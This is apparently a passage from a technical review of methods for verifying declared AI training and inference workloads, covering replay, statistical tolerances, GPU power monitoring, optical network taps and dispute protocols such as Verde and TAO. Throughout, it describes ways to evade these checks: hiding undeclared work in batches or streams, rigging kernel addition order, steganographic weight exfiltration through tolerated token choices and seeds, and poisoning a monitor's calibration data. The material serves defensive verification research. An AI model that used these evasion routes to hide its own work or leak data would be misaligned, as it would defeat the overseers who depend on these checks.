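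Some changes to a training run have larger effects than hardware noise. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data moved the final weights considerably further than changing the GPU did. A test could perhaps use this to detect a different data order, but their experiments used only small models and didn't measure error rates. The loss and update sizes alone are less informative. In Xia and colleagues' 200-step runs, ranking the steps by how unusual they looked gave an AUC of 0.73–0.82 for a quadrupled learning rate and 0.42–0.67 for skipped updates, which is not much better than guessing. For inference, Karvonen and colleagues separated runs with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from honest runs on several hardware set-ups. None of these training studies reports a comparable test of whether runs with altered data or settings can be distinguished from honest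 runs on different GPUs.

A replay with a tolerance should easily catch crude changes. At the skipped update in the 7-billion-parameter run, for example, the weights didn't move at all, while the replay gave an update size of 0.06. Swapping one training example for a poisoned one is a harder case. Suppose that the gradients of the n examples in a batch are equally long and point in unrelated directions. Their average is then 1/√n times as long as one of them, and swapping one example moves the average by √2/n times that length. The relative change is

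(√2/n) / (1/√n) = √(2/n),

or 25% for a batch of 32 and 4.5% for a batch of 1,000. Cankaya found that merely changing the CUDA version could alter a model's activations by 1–5%. If gradients vary as much between GPU types, rounding noise could hide a swapped example in a large batch. An exact replay of that step would expose the swap, provided that the declared batch didn't already contain the poisoned example.

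## What can neither an exact match nor a passed test prove?

An exact match shows only that the declared computation, run on the declared input, gives the declared output. A passed statistical test shows the same thing less precisely. A verifier wants to know much that neither can show, such as whether the training data was poisoned. If the prover declared a poisoned training example, a replay would still match, because the prover did train on it.

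### Properties that leave no trace

Cankaya and *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* report that neither bitwise replay nor statistical verification can detect changes in pipeline parallelism, the contents of neighboring sequences or the number of concurrent CUDA streams. With batch-invariant kernels, neither method can detect changes in batch size either. Statistical tests usually also miss changes in tensor parallelism and decode batch size.

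A prover could use each of these properties to hide work. It could run a different program in a second stream on the same GPU, which would delay the declared answers but need not change their bits. It could also truthfully declare a batch size of 64 but fill four of the places with private work, and a verifier who replayed one of the other 60 sequences would get a match. Recording whole batches, which Cankaya mentions as an option, makes this harder because the prover must then supply a correct answer for whatever it claims was in those four places. It could still claim they held old prompts whose answers it had stored, so the verifier should look for repeats.

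Output bits also contain no record of time, so a faster kernel that keeps the declared order of addition goes unnoticed.

Cankaya's remedy is to require kernels whose rounding reveals the property in question. Rounding in ordinary kernels already reveals batch size, though imperfectly. A kernel designed for this purpose could use a different order of addition for every batch size, for example by starting the sum at a different block, without requiring extra additions.

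Cankaya doesn't measure the overhead of such kernels. Someone would have to write and maintain them outside NVIDIA's library, and they could be slower than NVIDIA's, as Yang and colleagues' copies of cuBLAS kernels were. The operator would also need the verifier's approval before switching to a faster kernel, and its answers would still vary with traffic.

A more serious objection is that rounding reveals the order of addition, and a prover who controls the software can choose that order. It could process twelve sequences while adding numbers in the order that the declared kernel uses for eight. Xin and colleagues' Detent, which fixes the choice of kernel before a service starts, suggests that this might reduce speed only slightly. One GPU can also split a sum into four pieces and combine them just as four GPUs would. Cankaya's experiments used unmodified inference engines, so they don't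 test a prover who does this. Rounding can expose extra sequences in standard software, but the verifier needs evidence from outside the outputs to catch a prover who rewrites its kernels.

### Information hidden in the answers

A tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. If the verifier would accept any of several tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry information. Rinberg and colleagues limit the amount without having to guess the attacker's method. If the verifier would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, an answer that passes can carry at most

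log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + log₂|A₃| + … bits.

A position with one acceptable token carries no information, and a position with two carries one bit. In their experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, 1,000 tokens could carry at most 20 bits. If every token could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, the same 1,000 tokens could carry about 16,600 bits.

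Rinberg and colleagues report that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector reduces the information an attacker can send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. The paper gives the corresponding false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. However, the attacker could still send up to 5 gigabytes a day, which is ample for passwords or source code. They also measured this on ordinary chat prompts, and acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more undetermined positions.

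A better test can't entirely remove this room for hiding information. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theorem from research on hidden messages. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any test that runs in reasonable time, there is a way to hide nearly as much information as the honest variation contains, with almost no added risk of being flagged. That method may be too slow to use, but the result suggests that the surest way to limit how much can be hidden is to reduce the honest variation itself.

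A verifier can still catch many leaks by combining weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, describe a monitor that checks each answer for a mismatch too large to be an ordinary near-tie. Suppose that at most a share q of honest answers contain one. The monitor's evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

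1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The monitor chooses λ, which works like the stake in a bet, before it sees the answer. With q = 0.1 and λ = 1, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1.9 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.9. For an honest server these factors average 1 at most, so the evidence has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing the same again for error in estimating q gives a total false-alarm probability of at most 1%. Unlike the daily checks discussed earlier, this monitor does not produce more and more false alarms over time, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used for calibration.

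Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on resampled streams of 250 answers from four models, and no honest stream set it off. When the attacker didn't know the sampling seed, the monitor raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seed sometimes escaped detection. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a leak of 0.03 bits per token never caused an alarm. At that rate, an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 15 answers of 600 tokens, but leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens.

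They also tried an alarm rule of their own, which went off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier labeled "dangerous". It went off on at least 98% of honest streams.

Exact replay lowers the bound to zero bits if every token must match under a seed that the prover can't influence, because only one token is then acceptable at each position. But the zero bound applies only to answers that the verifier replays. At OpenRouter's scale, the daily sample of 3,200 discussed earlier would almost certainly miss any particular answer, and a single false answer could carry an encryption key many times over. Random sampling is therefore a good defense against the theft of a whole model, which requires a great many false answers, but a poor defense against the leak of a small secret.

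Some channels remain even if the verifier replays everything. Rinberg and colleagues assume trusted random numbers, complete logs that nobody can alter, and no side channels such as the timing of replies. An exact match doesn't prove that any of these assumptions hold. For instance, a prover that can choose the seeds can send information through its answers, even though every answer replays perfectly.

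### Work that nobody declared

A verifier samples records from the prover's list, so it can catch a false record but not an omitted one. Suppose a data center has 1,000 GPUs. The operator truthfully declares everything that 900 of them do and trains a secret model on the other 100. Every declared computation will pass, whether the verifier uses exact replay or a statistical test. The 96% chance of detection calculated earlier is the chance of finding false records among the declared ones, and here there are none.

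Baker and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate problem: the verifier has to account for the use of every known data center and establish that no hidden ones exist. Replay can help account for known data centers when the rounding in a declared answer points to an undeclared workload that ran alongside it. It can't help rule out hidden data centers, so for that they look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

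Network traffic is one source of evidence about known sites. A device on the cables could hash everything that passes, and the verifier could then require each hash to match a declared input or output. An undeclared output would have no match. But the device covers only data that crosses a monitored cable. Training spread over many servers exchanges data constantly, while a job that fits inside one server may send very little.

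Comparing power use with the declared jobs can reveal undeclared work that sends no data. If 1,000 GPUs are available for 24,000 GPU-hours a day and the declared jobs need 21,000, power meters could help show whether the GPUs were idle for the other 3,000. It is harder to know how long a declared job should take. If the prover says a job ran at 30% of the chips' peak speed but it actually ran at 40%, the job took three quarters of the declared time. The prover can use the remaining quarter for other work, and the chips look busy throughout. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency, and the corresponding power use, among the open research problems.

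*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a more detailed check, which compares a GPU's electric current with recordings of the declared work. Kimpson clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The detector was trained only on permitted work (prefill, decode and idle time). It divided the recording into five-second windows and flagged any window that differed from the training data by more than a set threshold. Kimpson chose the threshold using separate recordings of decode and idle time.

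The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The detector was also run as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three out of five windows were flagged. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

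The false-alarm figures rest on little data. The test day included less than half an hour of decode, so 0.6% means two windows out of 340. The monitor raised no alarm during that time, but the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would produce about 27,000 a day in a data center with 10,000 GPUs.

The detector's scores for declared decode overlapped slightly (AUC 0.994) with those for one type of hidden training, in which a training program ran alongside inference and neither paused for the other. Training and undeclared work unrelated to AI scored in the same range, so an alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, not that it trained a model. Kimpson didn't test undeclared inference, which would probably be hard to tell from declared inference because the detector learns to accept that kind of work.

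The check also depends on honest reference recordings, and the operator controls the GPU while the verifier makes them. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows that set the threshold, the detector stopped flagging that type of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training that closely resembles what an operator might hide. The experiment used one GPU and disguises that didn't adapt to the detector, so it provides little evidence about how the check would perform on a large cluster with a determined adversary.

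Power measurement and replay can strengthen each other. Kimpson cites related work in which power data put a much tighter limit on hidden computing once the verifier could rerun the declared jobs. Replaying the declared work on a trusted machine can show how long it takes and how much power it uses, which leaves the operator less room to exaggerate either.

### Correct work for a forbidden purpose

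Even a complete and truthful declaration may describe something an agreement prohibits. Both kinds of replay check that model f, run on data x, produces output y. They don't check whether the agreement allows f or x, or what anyone will do with y.

Baker and colleagues treat the properties of models, data and code as a separate subject of verification. One of their examples is a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely. Replay can't perform that test, but it can help detect a developer who submits a safe model for testing and then serves a different one. The verifier replays a sample of the service's answers with the tested weights to check whether they came from the same model. A statistical test can also check this, but it might miss a change to the weights that is small enough to stay within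 its tolerance.

Data and code need their own inspection. Replaying a training step confirms that the prover used the declared examples, but not that the examples are harmless or permitted. A program that the prover calls inference might contain disguised training, which a replay would simply reproduce. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial replay as an unsolved problem.

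An output's bits do not show how it is used afterward. A million correct solutions to mathematics problems might go to students, or they might become training data for a prohibited model at another site. Similarly, replay can show a commercial customer that a supplier ran the right model, but not that the supplier deleted the customer's prompts. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude from their defense a model whose intended behavior includes revealing its own weights. Its answers would pass an exact replay because the model computed them correctly.

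A technical rule can also fail to achieve its purpose even when the prover complies with it. A verifier might confirm that training a model took fewer operations than a treaty's limit, yet the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues say that deciding which technical rules achieve a policy's aims requires separate analysis. Checking many of those rules would require testing the model, its training data or its code, which a prover may be unwilling to show a rival.

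## How is a mismatch settled when neither side trusts the other's machines?

A mismatch is useful evidence only if both sides accept the replay that revealed it. An exact replay usually needs the prover's type of GPU, but in an agreement between rival states the verifier may suspect that the prover's government has tampered with those chips. A statistical test can run on hardware the verifier trusts, but its tolerance allows some cheating to go undetected. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider an attacker who controls every answer from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running inference at full capacity. They estimate that this attacker could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in the token choices a statistical test tolerates, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days.

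### Two replay machines

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a design that uses both kinds of check. The verifier controls and trusts one replay machine, but its hardware doesn't match the prover's GPUs. This machine reruns a sampled computation and checks whether the claimed output is within the range that rounding in an honest run could produce. The second machine is a copy of the prover's hardware and software, so it can reproduce the prover's bits, but the verifier doesn't trust it.

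The untrusted machine receives the claimed input but never the claimed output, because a tampered machine that had the output could return a copy without running the model. The machine therefore connects to the outside only through a controlled channel, which delivers the input, collects the result and compares it with the prover's claim. In a decode replay with teacher forcing, the prover's tokens are part of the input, so the verifier has to withhold something else, such as the final activations or their hash.

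A prover could still hide a signal to the copy in the input. The trusted machine limits what the signal can achieve, because the claimed output must be close to a correct one. But the trusted machine can't detect a false claim, such as a wrong batch size, if its effect on the output is hidden by cross-hardware noise. For example, the prover could tamper with the copy so that a certain pattern in the sampling seed makes it round as if it were processing twelve sequences. The prover could then process twelve, declare eight and pass both checks. To guard against this, the verifier could repeat some of the samples with a CPU emulator.

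*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026 working draft) allows the exact replay to use either emulation or untrusted matching hardware. With untrusted hardware, a small secure computer called the "instructor" sends inputs to a fast accelerator called the "executor" and compares the results with the claims. Comparing bits is simple enough that each side could build its own instructor from minimal hardware. The executor can be an ordinary commercial chip.

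### Devices that watch each other

The first version of the two-machine design needed two network taps, devices that read the traffic on a cable. One tap hashed everything that entered or left the prover's servers and sent the hashes to the verifier. The other controlled the untrusted machine's channel. Both sides had to trust both taps, since a compromised tap could hide cheating by the prover or leak the prover's secrets.

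A chip that two rivals both trust is very hard to make. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. Because this adds no circuitry, it is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

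The revised design uses passive optical splitters instead. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no transistors or software, so both sides can inspect it. When the verifier's tap sends a hash along a fiber, a splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the signal. The prover computes the same hash from its own data and checks that the tap sent nothing else. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the prover from interfering with the signal.

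Light can also carry hidden information in its timing, wavelength or polarization. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own device, which converts it to electricity and then back into new light, sent on a fixed schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's tap for comparison.

The tap also overwrites parts of the network traffic that could conceal messages. Some of these parts must be random for security, but neither side should control the random numbers. Each side first commits to a number by sending its hash, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. For example, if the numbers are 1011 and 0110, writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match gives 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each chose its number before seeing the other's. The same method could supply the models'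 sampling seeds, which a prover could otherwise use to send information.

With splitters in place, Cankaya removes the tap at the untrusted machine and lets the verifier's trusted machine control the untrusted one. The prover no longer has to trust the verifier's machine either, because the prover can observe every bit that machine sends to the verifier.

So far, the tap exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. Cankaya estimates that a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need about 400 gigabits per second, roughly 10,000 times as much. Commercial network hardware can process data at that speed, but Cankaya and colleagues still call for a physical demonstration and for security specialists to attack the design.

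### Committing before the sample is drawn

The tap hashes the data in every group of network packets, and both sides keep the hashes. The prover also keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must deliver the matching data to a secure facility for replay.

Checking a sample of the computations works only if the prover commits to its results before the verifier chooses the sample. A prover that knew the sample in advance could run those computations honestly and cheat on the rest. Even if it learned the sample only after running everything, it could rerun the sampled computations correctly and submit the new results if it had not yet committed.

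The prover also needs to commit to its settings. The batch size, for example, doesn't normally cross the monitored cable, so the tap's hashes don't cover it. In the system overview's walk-through, the prover supplies the settings with the data, after the verifier has chosen which records to sample. If the prover could still edit the settings then, it could give the true batch size for the sampled records and false ones for the others. It should therefore regularly hash its log of settings and send those hashes to the verifier too.

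### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a replay doesn't match the prover's record and each side blames the other's machine, a neutral party could rerun the whole job, but it would need as much computing power as the machines it was judging. Arun and colleagues build on refereed delegation, a method from cryptography by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum that requires less computation from the neutral party, called the referee. If two machines start from the same input and finish with different outputs, there must be a first operation where they had the same inputs but got different results. The two sides can find that operation by comparing hashes of intermediate results, and the referee then needs to judge only that operation.

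Suppose the job has 4,096 operations and the sides first disagree at operation 1,300. In each round, they divide the disputed stretch into eight equal pieces, and each side commits to its result at the end of every piece. The first piece where their results differ becomes the disputed stretch for the next round.

| Round | Operations in dispute | Operations per piece | Last matching result | First differing result |
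|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4,096 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 1,025–1,536 | 64 | 1,280 | 1,344 |
| 3 | 1,281–1,344 | 8 | 1,296 | 1,304 |
| 4 | 1,297–1,304 | 1 | 1,299 | 1,300 |

Each side sends 32 hashes instead of 4,096. Dividing n operations into N pieces at a time takes about log n / log N rounds. With eight pieces, that is four rounds here, because 8⁴ = 4,096. Halving the stretch each time would take twelve rounds.

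A dishonest side gains nothing by sending false hashes along the way. The two sides agree at the beginning and disagree at the end, so there is always a first operation where they differ. Both sides have the same inputs to that operation, and the honest side has the correct result.

In a neural network, some results skip several layers before another operation uses them, so both sides put the operations in one fixed order and hash everything that each piece of that sequence takes in and passes on.

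This procedure fails if honest machines round differently. The first differing hash would then probably come from harmless rounding in one of the earliest operations, and the search would stop there. Verde avoids this by making honest machines produce identical results, while TAO allows differences that are small enough.

### Verde recomputes one exact operation

In Arun and colleagues' Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers, called trainers. If their outputs differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out which are wrong. The trainers and the referee all use RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations so that every machine produces the same bits.

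For a training job, the referee first finds the disputed step. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and both trainers saved a checkpoint every 400. The referee compares the checkpoint hashes to find the first 400-step stretch that ended differently. The trainers rerun that stretch with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 steps with a checkpoint at each one. Finally, they rerun the disputed step and record its operations. In total, each trainer repeats 421 steps, or about 5% of the job.

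Each operation's record lists what the operation does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The trainers combine a step's records in a Merkle tree, whose single top hash changes if any entry changes. They use this top hash as the checkpoint's hash, so a trainer can't change the records after the disputed step is known.

The referee then compares the two records of the first operation on which the trainers differ. If the records list different operations or connections, the referee consults the agreed model. If the input hashes differ, it checks which input came from the starting checkpoint or the earlier operation. Neither check requires running any of the model's arithmetic. The referee recomputes the operation only if the inputs agree and the outputs differ, and whichever trainer's output doesn't exactly match the result is wrong.

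If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the correct output. The referee must also be honest and know the agreed model, starting weights and training data. If all the trainers are dishonest but give different outputs, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's wrong output. If they all give the same wrong output, no dispute begins. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, such as one in a shared data center.

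The method at least doubles the computation, because two trainers do the whole job and RepOps slows both down. Saving 20 checkpoints at each level keeps the repeated work in a dispute under 6% of the job, and saving 100 keeps it under 1.1%. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take a few hundred gigabytes, but this counts only the weights. With the optimizer's averages, the total would be about 1.9 terabytes in 32-bit format. Hashing one full checkpoint of that model took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. The referee's operation should need about a hundredth of the resources of running the model, but the published benchmarks don't include the time a complete dispute takes.

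### TAO uses error limits and a vote

Yao and colleagues let the prover use ordinary GPU kernels. The prover sends a coordinator a commitment to the model, input, output and settings. The coordinator enforces deadlines and holds deposits. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time. A challenger who reruns the job and finds a difference beyond the measured limits can start a dispute.

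In each round, the prover splits the disputed operations into pieces and commits to each piece's inputs and outputs. Hashes can't show whether two results are close, so the challenger compares the actual numbers. It picks the first piece where the results differ by more than the measured limits, which means it accepts all the earlier pieces. Once only one operation is in dispute, both sides use the same agreed inputs, so tolerated rounding from earlier operations doesn't count against either side. A side that misses a deadline loses.

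TAO can judge that operation in two ways. Suppose the correct result is 2, the limit derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic is 0.005, and the limit measured on real GPUs is 0.00001. If the prover claims 2.01, the error exceeds the theoretical limit. The challenger then demands a proof that the result is within that limit, and the prover loses because it can't provide one. If the prover claims 2.001, the theoretical check is inconclusive, so several committee members rerun the operation and vote on whether the error is within the measured limits. Here they should reject it. (Real operations return many numbers, and the measured limits apply to the distribution of their errors.)

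Unlike the theoretical check, the committee's tighter check relies on most of the committee's members being honest. A dishonest majority could approve a false result or reject a correct one. If 30% of the pool were dishonest and the coordinator drew members at random, a committee of seven would have a dishonest majority about 13% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 2.6% of the time.

TAO does not assume that challengers are honest, because a challenger who loses forfeits a deposit. It does need someone to check the results, so Yao and colleagues set the reward for exposing a false result higher than the cost of exposing it. But challengers also pay to check results that turn out to be correct. If one job in 100 were false, finding it would take about 100 reruns, and the reward would have to cover all of them. Because challengers have less incentive to check when cheating is rare, TAO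 adds random audits funded by user fees.

The next table shows the measured cost of a dispute when the prover splits the operations in two each round. It gives the challenger's work as a multiple of one forward pass. Gas is the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain, the coordinator in this test, charges for computation.

| Model | Rounds | Challenger's work | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 | 1.98 million |
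| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.98 million |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 12 | 0.39–1.24 | 2.07 million |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 | 2.16 million |

Rerunning half of the operations, then half of the remainder and so on adds up to about one forward pass, though the amount varies because some operations take much more work than others. On BERT-large, splitting the operations into 12 or more pieces reduced the number of rounds from about 11 to about 3, and Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 pieces. An unchallenged result uses about 230,000 gas. The deterministic settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

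These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, ignored network delays, and covered a single forward pass on the language models. For longer answers, Yao and colleagues propose finding the first disputed token before searching for the operation, but they don't report testing this. With eight pieces per round, a 600-token answer would need up to four more rounds.

### Disputes between states

Verde and TAO establish which output is wrong but not why. The reason matters little in a commercial dispute, where the client rejects the output or the prover loses its deposit. An honest prover whose GPU had a temporary fault would still lose, because its output was wrong. Between states, the reason matters a great deal, and no court or coordinator can force either side to accept a finding.

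The system overview proposes a secure facility inside the prover's data center with at least three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data and replay the computation, and they must reach the same verdict before anything leaves the facility. A passed check reveals only which hashes the verifier challenged. Narrowing the dispute to a single operation could work well here, since the computers could do it without revealing the model to the verifier. But Verde and TAO were not designed to keep models secret, and neither was tested in such a facility.

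Cankaya lists three ways in which a check can fail:

- The prover can't supply data that matches its hash. This counts as a failed check, whatever the excuse.
- The replay doesn't reproduce the committed output. The settings may be false, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the prover may have run something else.
- The three computers disagree. No verdict leaves the facility, and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

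Requiring agreement gives each side a veto. If the prover cheated, its computer can return a different verdict instead of confirming it, which turns a clear finding into an unexplained disagreement. The third computer could show which one is the outlier, but only if both states trust its owner and the rules allow the facility to reveal each verdict. The verifier could also abuse the veto by making its computer disagree whenever a certain bit of the prover's secrets is 1, leaking one bit each time. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such disagreements they will tolerate.

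The hardest problem is deciding whether a mismatch was deliberate, since it could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the verifier's software. The checks won't deter a state that can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but false alarms will destroy the agreement if its rival treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

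According to the system overview, checks deter cheating when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. But a state suffers that loss only if a mismatch leads to a finding of guilt. If an audit has a 96% chance of producing a mismatch, but only one mismatch in ten leads to such a finding, the chance of punishment is 9.6%. The loss must then be ten times as large to deter cheating as well as it would if every mismatch led to a finding of guilt.

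Cankaya says that before such a system goes into use, tests should identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and the two states should agree on a series of increasingly thorough disclosures and investigations that "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice." The draft does not specify what these investigations would involve, partly because that is a political question.

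### What further checks could show

Some of the steps follow from how replay works. The table assumes that the first replay was a bitwise check on matching hardware, and shows what each result would suggest.

| Further check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the replay on the same machine | The result changes | A random kernel or a passing fault in the replay machine |
| | The result stays the same | A fault that persists, false settings, or an error on the prover's side |
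| Replay on a second matching machine | It matches the prover's record | The first replay machine is faulty |
| | It matches the first replay | The prover's record or hardware is wrong |
| Replay on the prover's original GPU, without the claimed output | It matches the prover's record | That GPU has a persistent fault or someone has tampered with it |
| Replay with other settings | One setting matches the record | The prover declared that setting incorrectly, by accident or on purpose |

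The second machine should come from a different owner, and preferably a different production batch, so it is less likely to share a defect or tampering with the first. Even then, a temporary fault in the prover's GPU looks like a single deliberate lie if no other setting reproduces the record. Narrowing the dispute might not help either, because an honest prover can't recreate the fault, and so can't show where its computation went wrong unless it saved intermediate results during the original run.

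Fuller disclosure could show whether a mismatch is part of a pattern. The prover might first reveal which GPU did the work, then the settings for neighboring passes, then the records of the whole batch, and finally the server's logs. A logging bug would probably make the recorded batch sizes sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas a prover hiding sequences would always declare too few. A biased bug could also cause consistent undercounting, so inspectors might need to run the logging software themselves. The prover should commit to all these records beforehand, since it could otherwise invent an innocent explanation after the mismatch.

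The number of mismatches is also evidence. The states could compare it with the rate found in honest operation, as with the alarms of a statistical test, and move to the next level of disclosure when the number exceeds a threshold. A careful cheat could still stay below that threshold. If the verifier samples one record in 100,000, one extra mismatch every ten days corresponds to about 100,000 false records in that time.

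Missing outputs need a similar baseline. Using failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If a prover could choose where each failure cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure could carry about 13 bits. The prover could then send roughly a kilobit a day, enough for several encryption keys, without exceeding the expected number of failures.

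None of these works reports the tests needed to set such thresholds. The two states could run known workloads together, introduce a flipped bit, a wrong log entry or a library update, and record the mismatches each causes. Their agreement would also have to specify who investigates, how long each stage may take, and how the secure facility can raise an alarm that neither side can block or fake.

The procedure for settling a mismatch would also need a rule for a prover who refuses the next level of disclosure. A verifier could use false mismatches to extract secrets if refusal counted as proof of cheating, but a guilty prover could end any investigation if refusal had no consequences.
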